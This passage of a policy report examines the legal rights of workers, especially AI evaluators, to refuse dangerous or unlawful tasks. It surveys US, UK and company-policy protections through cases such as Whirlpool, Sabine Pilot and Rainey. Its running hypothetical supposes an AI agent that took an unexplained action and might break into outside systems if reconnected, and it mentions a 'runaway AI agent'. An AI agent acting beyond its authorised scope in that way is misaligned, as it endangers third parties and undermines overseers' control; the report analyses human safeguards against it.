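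Texas has a much narrower rule. Michael Hauck, a deckhand for Sabine Pilot Service, was ordered to pump the boat's bilges into the water. He saw a notice on board that this was illegal, phoned the Coast Guard to check, and refused. The company said it fired him for other failings, such as refusing to swab the deck. In *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), the Texas Supreme Court created an exception for workers fired *solely* for refusing to perform an illegal act, and limited it to acts that carry criminal penalties.

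Under that test, an evaluator in Texas would lose if the company could show that a late report or a quarrel with a colleague also contributed to the dismissal. The evaluator would also have to show that restarting the agent was a crime. New York doesn't recognize the claim at all. Its highest court declined to create it in 1983, so workers there depend on section 740 and other statutes.

### Refusing as a group

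The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees in the United States, with or without a union, when they act together for "mutual aid or protection." In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled for seven non-union machinists who had walked out of a bitterly cold workshop. The same law can sometimes protect evaluators who stop work together.

A worker who refuses alone can also qualify for protection if a union contract supports the refusal. James Brown drove a rubbish truck for City Disposal Systems in Michigan. In May 1979 his truck needed repair, and his supervisors told him to take another. He had recently seen that truck nearly cause a collision because of its brakes, so he refused, went home and lost his job. His union's contract with the company allowed drivers to refuse unsafe vehicles unless the refusal was unjustified, though Brown hadn't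 mentioned the contract.

In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Brown had engaged in group activity. The Court reasoned that a worker who honestly and reasonably invokes a right from a collective agreement is continuing the group effort that secured that right, even if he doesn't cite the clause. In the same year, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, decided *Meyers Industries*, the case of Kenneth Prill, another driver who refused to take out a vehicle with bad brakes. Prill had no union contract, and the Board held that the act does not protect a worker who acts only for himself.

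The evaluator is in Prill's position. Speaking for colleagues, or trying to get them to object as well, would strengthen the evaluator's case. But the act protects employees' interests as employees, and the people at risk from the agent are strangers on the internet. In 2004 the Board refused to protect nurses at a care home who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they had done it for the patients. Evaluators could try to connect the danger to their own working lives, for example by arguing that they might be blamed for an accident.

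The other difficulty is that the Board generally treats declining part of a job while still being paid for the rest as an unprotected partial strike. A team that kept working but refused to connect the agent might have less protection than a team that walked out altogether, but an employer can permanently replace workers who strike over working conditions. A clause like Brown's avoids the problem because the contract itself permits the worker to decline the task.

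The act doesn't protect independent contractors, government employees or supervisors, and the Supreme Court has also excluded managers who shape company policy. These supervisors and managers are often the people best placed to stop a test. Senior researchers aren't excluded for their seniority alone, but a team leader who uses their own judgement to assign evaluations probably counts as a supervisor.

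The act doesn't cover Google DeepMind's staff in London either, but their union campaign seeks a right to refuse that would resemble Brown's clause. Steinhorn reports that organisers want the right to cover technology that might help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally binding unless it is in writing and contains a term making it binding. Staff would therefore have firmer protection if the refusal clause became part of each person's employment contract.

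### What company policies promise

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026), revised on 12 January, prohibits retaliation for "refusing to participate in misconduct". It applies to employees, contractors and interns. Misconduct includes breaches of the law and of OpenAI's own policies, so the protection, as written, is broader than that of section 1102.5.

OpenAI's policy doesn't protect every refusal of an unsafe task, because it has a separate category for "AI Safety Concerns", meaning good-faith concerns that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI promises not to punish staff for raising these concerns, but doesn't promise the same to staff who decline work because of them. An evaluator who thought the restart was dangerous could object to it under the policy, but to refuse it, they would need to argue that the restart was misconduct.

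The two categories overlap. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework, as an example of a safety concern, but it also lists intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. Refusing to join in a deliberate breach of the framework ought to qualify under the misconduct category, but the company could argue that the breach is a safety concern instead.

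The definition of retaliation also leaves room for argument because it excludes "honest feedback or performance management," and a manager might record a refusal as poor performance. The procedure isn't designed for disputes that must be settled within days, either. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, so a model due for release on Friday could be public for weeks before the update arrives.

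Anthropic has published a policy on reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) notes that this isn't a complete whistleblowing policy, and that Anthropic's policies for other misconduct were not yet public. AIWI describes protection for people who report but mentions none for people who decline a task.

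The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) that Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's general code of conduct bars retaliation against staff who report possible violations or take part in investigations, but it does not extend this protection to staff who refuse work.

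Workers may not be able to enforce even OpenAI's promise. AIWI warns that internal policies create legal rights only if they do so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them, and American technology companies routinely include at-will terms that preserve their freedom to dismiss workers. AIWI's preliminary assessment in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* is that OpenAI's protections against retaliation may be voluntary. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most OpenAI staff work at will and could lose valuable future payouts if dismissed.

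Whether workers can enforce a company policy depends partly on state law. New Jersey's courts have enforced promises in staff handbooks since 1985 unless the employer included a clear and prominent disclaimer. California's courts consider personnel policies as evidence of an implied contract, but a signed at-will agreement usually defeats the claim.

Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 shows how much can depend on a company's goodwill. He risked losing vested shares worth nearly $2 million by refusing to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI announced that it would not cancel anyone's vested shares and promised to drop the clause from future exit paperwork. The change came from public pressure, and LawAI observes that the law that had allowed OpenAI to demand such agreements stayed the same.

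A published promise can still be useful as evidence. If OpenAI fired an evaluator for insubordination, the evaluator could cite the company's policy to show that OpenAI accepts some refusals as legitimate. In a California court, that might help prove why the company fired them, but the evaluator would first have to identify the law that restarting the agent would have broken.

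## Rights to refuse physically dangerous work

Most of the general laws that might help the evaluator depend on the restart being illegal. An older group of rules protects workers who refuse a task because it could kill or injure somebody, even if no law forbids the task. Agencies and legislators wrote these rules with factory workers, train crews and truck drivers in mind, and most of them assume that the danger is physical and immediate. The evaluator's problem is similar in that the restart may be dangerous without being unlawful, but it differs in almost every other way.

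### The American workplace safety rule

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires American employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Section 11(c) bars them from punishing employees for exercising "any right afforded by" the act. The act doesn't mention a right to refuse work, but the Secretary of Labor inferred a limited one in a regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) applies the regulation when workers complain of retaliation.

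Under the regulation, workers generally have no right to walk off the job over unsafe conditions, because they can ask the employer to fix the hazard or ask OSHA to inspect it. OSHA (1983) repeated this to a man who had written to President Reagan about his complaint against the Parke-Davis Company. It told him that the exception applies only when all of its conditions are met.

Garrahan (2016), then head of OSHA's whistleblower directorate, set out five conditions for the agency's staff in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*.

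The worker must fear death or serious injury, in circumstances where a reasonable person would conclude that the danger was real. One worker asked for a second person to help him avoid hitting pedestrians and colleagues with a large machine that had many blind spots. The company replied that none of its other operators used a helper, and he left the site. His complaint failed because OSHA decided he had no reasonable fear of death or serious injury. The memo doesn't explain whether it mattered that the danger was mostly to other people.

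The refusal must be in good faith, which rules out a worker who cites a hazard to get out of an unpleasant shift.

The worker must also have had no reasonable alternative. Investigators ask whether a different task was available, or whether the worker could easily have done the same task more safely.

The law protects a refusal only if there was too little time to remove the danger through the usual enforcement channels. OSHA staff had been reading this as a duty to call the agency before refusing. They rejected complaints from a labourer fired about ten minutes after he declined to drive a forklift he said nobody had trained him to use, and from a pipefitter who stopped welding when the lights went out. Garrahan told them to ask first whether the worker had time to call.

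Finally, the worker must, where possible, have asked the employer to correct the danger, without success. One man who worked with lead-contaminated waste arrived to find that his employer had replaced his usual protective suit with one made of a different material. He asked for the old kind, and when the employer said no, he refused to work and lost his job. On those facts, he met this condition.

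OSHA closed 165 complaints in the 2014 fiscal year and 138 the year after because it judged the refusal unprotected. These were less than 4 per cent of the section 11(c) complaints it closed administratively, but some of the decisions were probably wrong. In about 22 per cent of the cases that went before two internal review bodies in 2014, the refusal rule may have been misapplied. If specialists make mistakes with the five conditions, a worker with ten minutes to apply them will also make mistakes.

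Garrahan also reminded staff that a worker who fails the test may still have a claim. Many workers complain about a hazard before they refuse to work near it, and section 11(c) can protect the complaint even when it doesn't protect the refusal.

### The guard screen at Whirlpool

The Supreme Court upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall, Secretary of Labor* (1980). Whirlpool made household appliances at a plant in Marion, Ohio, where overhead conveyors carried parts. A wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught any that fell. Maintenance workers spent several hours a week clearing the screen and replacing the paper that caught dripping grease. They could usually stand on the iron frames that supported the mesh, but sometimes they had to step on the mesh.

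Several workers at Whirlpool had fallen partly through the wire mesh, and one had fallen to the floor and survived. In 1973 the company began to install heavier wire. On 28 June 1974 a maintenance worker fell to his death through a section the company had not yet replaced. Whirlpool then made some repairs and banned workers from stepping on the mesh or its frames. It told them to stand on raised platforms and pull fallen parts off the mesh with hooks.

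On 7 July, two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, told the plant's maintenance superintendent that the screen was still unsafe. He disagreed but let them show their foreman the places that needed repair. Two days later, unhappy with the response, they asked the plant safety director how to contact OSHA. He told them they "had better stop and think about what [they] were doing", then gave them the contact details. Deemer spoke to an OSHA official the same day.

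When the pair arrived for the night shift on 10 July, the foreman told them to do their usual work on a section of the old screen. This order appears to have broken the company's own ban. They refused, and the company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift. It later put written reprimands in their files.

The Secretary of Labor sued to have the reprimands removed and the lost pay restored. The trial judge found that the danger was real, that the men's fear was genuine and that they had no reasonable alternative, but ruled against them because he thought the regulation went beyond the act. An appeals court reversed that ruling, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation.

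Whirlpool pointed out that Congress had dropped a "strike with pay" provision from the act and had refused to let Labor Department officials shut down plants without a court order. The company argued that the regulation gave workers a power that Congress had denied to the government's own experts.

The Court answered that the "strike with pay" provision dealt with toxic substances and would have taken effect only 60 days after an official finding. Congress's rejection of it therefore did not rule out refusals in "highly perilous and fast-moving situations". The regulation let workers keep themselves out of danger, but it did not let them shut a plant, order the employer to fix the hazard, or clear other people from the area. A worker who refused also risked a court later finding the refusal unreasonable and letting the punishment stand.

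The Court said that the regulation doesn't require employers to pay workers who refuse tasks. It only forbids employers to treat them less favourably than others in a similar position. The reprimands plainly broke that rule, but the Court left it to the trial court to decide whether docking the six hours' pay did too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981) therefore slightly overstates the ruling in reporting that employers have no obligation to pay for the time.

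The Secretary of Labor could infer a right to refuse dangerous work only because section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act protects "any right afforded by" the act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act instead lists particular acts of reporting and assisting investigations. That would give the Labor Department much less room to infer a right to refuse, so any protection for refusing AI tasks will probably have to be explicit.

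Official enforcement was also slow. OSHA cited Whirlpool over the fatal fall, demanded immediate correction and proposed a $600 penalty. A review commission upheld the citation almost five years after the accident, then gave the company another six months to fix the problem. Deemer and Cornwell had followed the approved procedure, but it could not have protected them on the night of 10 July.

### Railroad workers and truck drivers

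American transport law sets different conditions for refusing work. The railroad rule, 49 U.S.C. 20109(b), is close to OSHA's regulation but stricter about urgency. According to OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)*, a reasonable person would have to see an imminent danger of death or serious injury and no time to remove it without refusing. The worker must also act in good faith and have no reasonable alternative.

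Where possible, the worker must also have told the railroad about the hazard and about "the intention not to perform further work" unless the railroad corrects the hazard immediately. A complaint that only describes the hazard does not meet this requirement.

The statute doesn't specify whose death or injury counts. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)* (2019) reads this part of the law as covering the safe operation of the railroad as well as the safety of its workers, so danger to passengers probably counts. The statute also lets workers refuse to authorise the use of track and equipment they inspect or repair. That right would make little sense if the law covered only the inspector's own safety, because an inspector who won't approve a cracked rail is usually protecting the people on the next train.

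This second kind of refusal is the closest match in transport law to an evaluator's job, because an evaluator asked to approve a model for release is also deciding whether other people can safely use something. But the railroad rule has gaps that an AI law should avoid. It doesn't cover refusals by employees of the railroad's contractors, and AI companies often use outside testers.

Truck drivers have the broader right. Under 49 U.S.C. 31105, which OSHA's *Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA)* reproduces, a driver may refuse to operate a vehicle because of a reasonable fear of serious injury "to the employee or the public". The fear must come from the vehicle's hazardous safety or security condition, and a reasonable person must also see a real danger of accident, injury or serious harm to health. The driver does not have to show that the danger was imminent or that there was no time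 to call an inspector.

But the notice condition is stricter. The driver "must have sought from the employer, and been unable to obtain, correction" of the hazard, and the statute doesn't add "where possible". OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA)* (2019) gives the example of a dump truck that is hard to steer because of a defective bolt. The driver tells the owner, who orders him to drive it anyway. The law protects the driver when he refuses because he or others could be badly hurt in a crash.

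A driver may also refuse a trip that would break a federal safety regulation, such as the limit on driving hours. For this kind of refusal, the desk aid follows *Koch Foods v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2013), in which a federal appeals court required an actual violation. A reasonable but mistaken belief about the law is not enough, and California's courts took the same position in *Nejadian*. If the vehicle seems dangerous, a driver who is unsure of the regulations is therefore safer asking for a repair and then refusing because of the danger.

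OSHA's guidance is inconsistent about whether a driver who refuses an illegal trip must ask for a correction. OSHA's summary *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* says the driver must, while the desk aid mentions the request only for refusals based on fear of injury. The summary also describes a similar rule for merchant sailors, which covers danger to the sailor, other sailors or the public and requires the sailor to have asked for a correction without success.

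### Britain's protection for "other persons"

British law applies the same rules across industries. Section 100 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee for certain actions over safety, and section 44 forbids lesser penalties. An amending order, *Employment Rights Act 1996 (Protection from Detriment in Health and Safety Cases)* (2021), extended the relevant part of section 44 from employees to workers, a wider category that includes some freelancers. According to *Employment protection*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the protection applies regardless of length of service. An evaluator in their first month at Google DeepMind could use it, although they would have too little service for an ordinary claim of unfair dismissal.

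Under the two sections, a worker who reasonably believes that a danger is "serious and imminent" may take "appropriate steps to protect himself or other persons from the danger". A worker who could not reasonably have averted the danger may also leave the workplace or refuse to return to it.

In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), summarised in the law firm Thompsons' case report *Harvest Press Limited v McCaffrey*, an employer tried to narrow the second of these. Mr Masiak had been a chef for just over a month when he refused to cook partly defrosted chicken, which he considered a hazard to public health, and left. An employment tribunal rejected his claim because it thought "other persons" meant other employees. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the phrase includes members of the public and sent the case back for another hearing. It did not decide whether the chicken was a serious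 and imminent danger.

The protection for taking "appropriate steps" may cover danger to people who are not near the workplace. In *Von Goetz v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust*, an appeal judge saw no reason to limit it to harm at the employee's place of work. In *Darren Rodgers v Leeds Laser Cutting Limited* (2022), Lord Justice Underhill said in the Court of Appeal that this remark has no bearing on the right to leave the workplace, but he did not reject it for protective steps. The right to leave applies only to a danger that the worker faces at the workplace, so an evaluator worried about an outside website would need to rely on the protection for steps.

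Neither right has a notice condition. Khaled Oudahar, a chef at a London health club, refused three times to mop behind the fryers because, he said, electric wires were hanging out of the wall. The maintenance manager told the company that the area was safe and that Oudahar had not mentioned any danger, and the company dismissed him. In *Oudahar v Esporta Group Ltd*, reported by Employment Cases Update, the appeal tribunal held that an employer's disagreement about the danger is irrelevant. A tribunal must decide for itself whether the employee's belief was reasonable and whether the employee took appropriate steps.

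The company objected that on this reading an employee could win without ever having mentioned a danger. The appeal tribunal accepted that this was possible in theory, but thought it would almost never happen if employers investigated before dismissing people, because someone who had really acted to avert a danger would rarely keep quiet about it.

Employers have a defence if the steps the employee took were so negligent that a reasonable employer might have dismissed them for it. The evaluator's company might argue that declining a safety test just before release was negligent.

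The European directive behind these provisions gives weaker protection when the danger is to other people. It requires employers to let workers act against such a danger when they cannot contact their immediate superior. The evaluator can contact the superior, who has just given the order, so the directive's text would not help an evaluator in Paris or Berlin unless national law went further.

### Which elements suit AI work

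Existing physical safety rules protect some AI workers. If a manager orders a technician to stand beside a robot that has just swung its arm at someone, the technician is in much the same position as Deemer and Cornwell. The evaluator is in no physical danger, so has no claim under OSHA's regulation, and the transport rules cover only their own industries. Of these rules, only the British one that covers danger to other people might protect the evaluator, if a tribunal accepted that the danger was serious and imminent.

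A legislature could still borrow the conditions on alternatives and correction, which would work well for AI. On Monday the evaluator could tell the manager, "I'll run these tests with internet access off, but I won't turn it on until somebody explains what the agent did." The evaluator would be offering a safer way to do the same task and identifying the hazard and the correction, much as the railroad rule requires. Most of the testing could continue, which partly answers the objection that a refusal leaves the model less tested.

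The clause would have to protect people other than the worker, and the truck drivers' rule shows that this takes only a few words. But a refusal protects other people less than it protects the person refusing. Deemer and Cornwell were safe as long as they stayed off the screen, even if someone else climbed onto it. If the evaluator declines and a colleague restarts the agent an hour later, the public is no safer. Canadian work refusal procedures reduce this problem by requiring employers to tell a replacement about the refusal.

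A right to refuse dangerous work is harder to apply when the harm is delayed. The Supreme Court upheld OSHA's regulation partly by distinguishing sudden dangers from slow ones such as toxic exposure, and many AI dangers are slow. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to publish a model's weights, and the engineer believes the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Any attack might be a year away, but the upload would take an afternoon, and the company could not recall the copies afterwards. A refusal clause could therefore judge urgency by when the chance to prevent the harm will end, rather than by when the harm will occur. *Masiak* leaves room for a similar argument, since undercooked chicken causes harm only after customers eat it.

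OSHA's urgency condition would need changes, because it depends on whether the worker had time to get help from an inspectorate. AI workers have no equivalent agency with a duty to inspect when they report an imminent danger. Applied literally, the condition would either be true of every refusal or mean nothing. The test could instead be whether anyone with the power to stop the task, including the company's own head of safety, had time to review it.

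The truck drivers' rule avoids the difficulty because it has no urgency condition and requires drivers to request a correction. It is probably the better starting point for AI. Employers could fairly object that, without an urgency condition, a worker might refuse to contribute to a project for months over a danger that a regulator had time to examine. Limiting the right to steps that are hard to reverse, such as a release or a connection to the internet, would answer much of that objection.

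Uncertainty may be the greatest obstacle for the evaluator, who has one unexplained action by an agent as evidence. Deemer and Cornwell could point to a recent death and several earlier falls, and the truck driver could feel the steering fail. But a worker does not always have to be right about the danger. Lord Justice Underhill said that section 100 should protect workers who flee a hypothetical green gas that turns out to be harmless, if their belief that it was dangerous was reasonable. OSHA also accepts railroad workers' reasonable mistakes about danger. The evaluator would need to show that the danger looked real on Monday, not that the agent would have broken into anything.

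The danger must also come from the task. Darren Rodgers, the laser cutter in the 2022 case, stayed away from work at the start of the Covid-19 lockdown because he feared for his children, one of whom had sickle cell anaemia. He lost because the tribunal found that he believed there was danger "all around" but not specifically at his large and fairly empty workplace. The judge worried that otherwise any employee could have refused any work because of the pandemic. Similarly, a researcher who thinks that all frontier AI development threatens humanity could not use a rule like this to refuse every assignment. The evaluator's concern is much more specific, since it involves one agent, one connection and one unexplained event.

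All these rules protect life and health, so they do not cover many AI incidents. The railroad and trucking laws mention "security" as well as safety, but a worker who refuses because of a hazard must still fear injury or death. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not qualify unless it put somebody in physical danger. To cover such cases, a legislature would have to let workers refuse tasks that threaten serious damage to computer systems or property, and decide how much damage justifies disobeying an order.

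The table compares the conditions for refusing dangerous work. It leaves out the separate American rules on refusing to break transport regulations.

| Rule | Danger | Urgency | What the worker must tell the employer | Whose safety counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2) | Death or serious injury | Too little time to use normal enforcement | Where possible, must ask for a correction and fail to get it | The worker's own |
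| Railroads, 49 U.S.C. 20109(b) | Death or serious injury | Imminent, with no time to remove the danger otherwise | Where possible, must report the hazard and the intention to stop unless the railroad fixes it | Not stated; OSHA includes safe operation of the railroad |
| Trucks, 49 U.S.C. 31105 | Serious injury from the vehicle's condition | None stated | Must ask for a correction and fail to get it | The worker and the public |
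| Merchant sailors, Seaman's Protection Act | Serious injury | None stated | Must ask for a correction and fail to get it | The sailor, other sailors and the public |
| UK sections 44 and 100, leaving the workplace | Serious danger that the worker could not reasonably avert | Imminent | Nothing | The worker |
| UK sections 44 and 100, protective steps | Serious danger | Imminent | Nothing | The worker and others, including the public |

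## Rights to refuse unlawful practices in nuclear, pipeline, consumer and financial law

Congress has written clauses letting workers refuse tasks that would break the rules of a particular industry, without having to show that anyone was in immediate danger. These clauses are meant for cases such as a manager ordering a worker to falsify an inspection record. The right to refuse dangerous work rarely helps in such cases, because signing a form doesn't injure anyone.

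### Nuclear workers

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Congress added whistleblower protection to the act in 1978 without mentioning refusals. In *Pensyl v. Catalytic* (1984), the Secretary of Labor inferred a right to refuse unsafe work. In October 1992 Congress added a clause expressly protecting workers who refuse to do unlawful work.

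Justia's *Employee protection* (2010) reproduces 42 U.S.C. 5851, which bars employers from punishing a worker who "refused to engage in any practice made unlawful" by the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 or the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The worker must first have "identified the alleged illegality" to the employer. The 1992 amendments extended the deadline for complaining to the Labor Department from 30 days to 180.

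The clause binds companies that hold or seek an NRC licence, along with their contractors and subcontractors. An AI law with the same coverage would protect many outside testers. But it might miss some, because independent evaluators often test a developer's models under a partnership rather than a paid contract, as Gitau and colleagues point out.

In 2005 Congress added the NRC and the Department of Energy to the list of employers. But according to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act*, workers still can't bring claims against either agency, because nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, which the act does not clearly give. Legislators who wanted a similar clause to protect government AI testers would have to give that consent expressly.

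A nuclear worker doesn't need to name the legal provision at stake, but must describe the problem well enough for the employer to investigate. OSHA gives the example of a janitor who refuses to enter parts of a plant and will say only that "it just isn't safe", which is probably too vague. The Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* (2015) summarises *Macktal v. Brown & Root*, in which a worker asked his managers to relieve him of his duties. He later claimed he had been asking for work that didn't require him to violate NRC procedures. The department's review board decided in 1998 that a reasonable person could only have taken the request as a resignation.

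A court could read "made unlawful" as requiring an actual violation, as a federal appeals court did with the truck drivers' rule in *Koch Foods*. OSHA, however, accepts a reasonable but mistaken belief under the nuclear clause. The wording partly supports this reading, since the worker has to identify only an *alleged* illegality.

The nuclear cases closest to an AI evaluator's job involve refusals to sign paperwork. OSHA's examples of protected activity include refusing to sign an inspection report that the worker reasonably believes would break nuclear safety law. In *Durham v. Georgia Power* (1986), the company suspended a worker who refused to sign part of a quality control form. His managers had already explained that work could not proceed without the signature and that signing would not breach any procedure. The judge found that the law would have protected him if they had asked him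 to falsify the form, but that he simply disagreed with them.

The same distinction would apply to an evaluator asked to certify that a model had passed its tests. Refusing to certify a test that never took place would be like refusing to falsify the form, but refusing because the tests were too easy would be closer to Durham's case, unless a rule specified how hard they had to be.

The Labor Department's digest also describes a company lawyer who concluded in a memo that a subsidiary had broken several environmental laws, then refused to tone the memo down. In 1988 a judge found that this refusal was also protected. An AI evaluator whose manager wants a softer account of a model's failures would be in a similar position.

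The nuclear statute can also protect someone who refuses dangerous work that breaks no rule. Its catch-all provision covers workers who assist in "any other action to carry out the purposes" of nuclear law, and OSHA applies it to refusals if the worker has told the employer about the hazard. In one of OSHA's examples, an employee sees dust at a work site, learns that the previous shift wore masks, asks for one and doesn't get it. The employee may refuse to continue unless the employer gives an adequate explanation. Some courts require the worker's action to concern nuclear safety "definitively and specifically".

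The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no catch-all of this kind. Adding the nuclear wording might achieve little, because a refusal can carry out the purposes of a safety law only if such a law exists.

None of these rules protects a worker who refuses a task only because they prefer a different method. A Hughes Aircraft employee named Crosby refused to work on a software project because he disliked its protocol. He relied on three environmental laws, and the Secretary of Labor applied the same test as in nuclear cases. The Secretary ruled against him in 1993 because he had not alleged that conditions were unsafe, and an appeals court agreed two years later. An evaluator who refused to run a test because a different benchmark would be more informative would probably lose for the same reason.

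### Pipeline workers

Congress reused the nuclear clause almost word for word in the Pipeline Safety Improvement Act of 2002, including the condition that the worker identify the alleged illegality. The text in OSHA's *Pipeline Safety Improvement (PSIA)*, 49 U.S.C. 60129, also covers practices that break "any other Federal law relating to pipeline safety". An AI clause would need to be similarly broad, because a clause limited to breaches of a single AI act would not cover computer crime law, which may be the law most relevant to a runaway AI agent.

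OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Pipeline Safety Improvement Act* (2022) describes a welder who refused to weld a corroded section of pipe because he believed it was unfit to carry natural gas. The law protected him at first because he had told his employer and reasonably believed that the weld would be illegal. He lost that protection when he kept refusing after a manager had investigated and adequately explained why the work was safe.

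Pipeline workers don't have to prove an actual violation either. Hinckley Allen's *Construction Newsletter March 2009* (2009) reports that this was the ruling in a case brought by workers named Rocha, whom a subcontractor had dismissed from a bridge project. The workers eventually lost the case.

These protections do not give workers a general power to stop other people's work. In *Lee v. Parker-Hannifin* (2015), a health and safety coordinator was worried about an evaporator that reclaimed precious metals from hazardous waste water. The company told him he had no authority to shut it down, but he shut it down and padlocked it. The company suspended him and later dismissed him. The Labor Department's review board ruled against him under the federal solid waste law.

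OSHA's pipeline guide, by contrast, treats an inspector's stop-work order to a grinding crew as protected. Inspectors presumably have the authority to give such orders. An evaluator who wanted to cut off the agent's internet access for the whole team, so that no colleague could restart it, would be much safer with written authority.

### Consumer products and consumer finance

Two later laws have no notice condition. In 2008 Congress added a whistleblower provision, 15 U.S.C. 2087, to the Consumer Product Safety Act. It binds manufacturers, private labellers, distributors and retailers. According to OSHA's *Retaliation Protection by Subject*, it protects workers who object to or refuse to take part in "any activity, policy, practice, or assigned task" that they reasonably believe violates the product safety laws or any order, rule, regulation, standard or ban under those laws.

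The consumer finance clause, 12 U.S.C. 5567, is part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and uses nearly the same words. It covers violations of any law, rule, order or standard that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can enforce. It protects employees whose tasks relate to consumer financial products or services.

These clauses have several advantages for workers over the nuclear one. The reasonable belief standard is in the text, so workers don't depend on an agency's generous reading. The clauses cover workers who "objected", which protects someone who tells a manager that an order is illegal and then carries it out. Workers also don't have to raise the problem before refusing, although staying silent makes retaliation harder to prove, as with the July 2026 proposal.

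Congress has since written similar clauses covering workers at food companies and carmakers. Engineers who build self-driving software for a carmaker may therefore already have the right to refuse tasks they reasonably believe violate federal vehicle safety rules.

### Federal employees and the Rainey case

American civil servants who thought an order was unlawful were long expected to follow it and challenge it afterwards, the principle in the title of Federal Times' *Do you have to obey now, grieve later* (2019). The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 made an exception for refusing "an order that would require the individual to violate a law". Managers had resisted such an exception. At a 1987 House hearing, the president of the Senior Executives Association said that employees should obey first except in life-threatening situations.

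Timothy Rainey tested the exception. At the State Department, he oversaw a contractor on a programme that trained African peacekeepers. In 2013 his supervisor ordered him to tell the contractor to rehire a subcontractor it had dismissed. Rainey refused because he believed this would break the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs government purchasing. He lost his duties overseeing the contract. According to the Merit Systems Protection Board, he said he also received a poor performance rating.

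The Board hears such complaints from federal employees. *News from the Federal Circuit* (2016) explains that they gained the right to bring refusal claims to it themselves in 2012. The Board's judge accepted Rainey's case and began a hearing, but before the second day the Supreme Court decided *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), about an air marshal who had disclosed plans to cut security on flights. The Court held that the word "law" in a neighbouring part of the act meant only a statute. This helped MacLean but ruined Rainey's case, because the rule against MacLean's disclosure and the rule Rainey had refused to break were both regulations.

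In *Rainey v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2016), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases, agreed that the refusal clause covered only statutes. The phrase "law, rule, or regulation" appeared eight lines above the clause, so the judges inferred that Congress had chosen the shorter wording deliberately. Rainey argued that it made no sense for an employee's protection to depend on whether Congress or an agency had written the rule. The court said his policy arguments were "not without force" and that Congress was free to change the statute.

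Representative Sean Duffy introduced a bill to do so less than four months later. President Trump signed it in June 2017 as the *Follow the Rules Act* (2017), which inserted the words "rule, or regulation" after "law". The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's report on the bill noted that employees had seldom used the original clause. In an estimate included in the report, the Congressional Budget Office expected few new cases. Even a 20 per cent rise in whistleblower cases, which the office thought unlikely, would cost less than $500,000 a year to process. This was a forecast, but it suggests that a broader right to refuse would not overwhelm the system with claims.

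The committee had deleted a provision limiting the change to later cases, because it thought the bill merely clarified what Congress had meant in 1989. The Board nevertheless held in *Fisher v. Department of the Interior* (2023) that the amendment was not retroactive, so this clause did not protect employees who had refused to break regulations before June 2017.

The statute excludes the intelligence agencies, so a civil servant who tests AI models for the Commerce Department would normally have the right, but one who does the same work at the National Security Agency would not.

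The table compares the five clauses.

| Clause | Rules the task must break | Is a reasonable mistake protected? | Must the worker tell the employer? | Whose workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 42 U.S.C. 5851 | Nuclear safety law | Yes, as OSHA reads it | Yes, by identifying the alleged illegality | Licence holders, applicants and their contractors |
| Pipelines, 49 U.S.C. 60129 | Federal pipeline safety law | Yes, as OSHA reads it | Yes, by identifying the alleged illegality | Pipeline owners, operators and their contractors |
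| Consumer products, 15 U.S.C. 2087 | Product safety laws, and orders, rules, standards and bans under them | Yes | No | Manufacturers, private labellers, distributors and retailers |
| Consumer finance, 12 U.S.C. 5567 | Laws, rules, orders and standards that the consumer finance bureau can enforce | Yes | No | Consumer finance companies and their service providers |
| Federal employees, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D) | Any law, rule or regulation | The text doesn't say so | No | Most federal agencies outside intelligence |

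### Applying these clauses to AI work

Some AI workers already have one of these rights. Federal law entitles rejected loan applicants to learn the specific reasons. If a bank told a data scientist to launch an AI lending model that couldn't supply those reasons, the data scientist could refuse under the consumer finance clause. An engineer at a toy company could refuse to ship a talking bear whose battery violated a federal standard, but would probably have no product standard to cite if the bear's chatbot encouraged children to play with matches.

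Researchers at contractor-run Department of Energy national laboratories can also file a complaint if they face retaliation for refusing to participate. The department's *Filing a complaint based on retaliation for refusal to participate* requires them to first ask the employer to correct the violation or remove the danger, and to report the violation or danger within 30 days of refusing.

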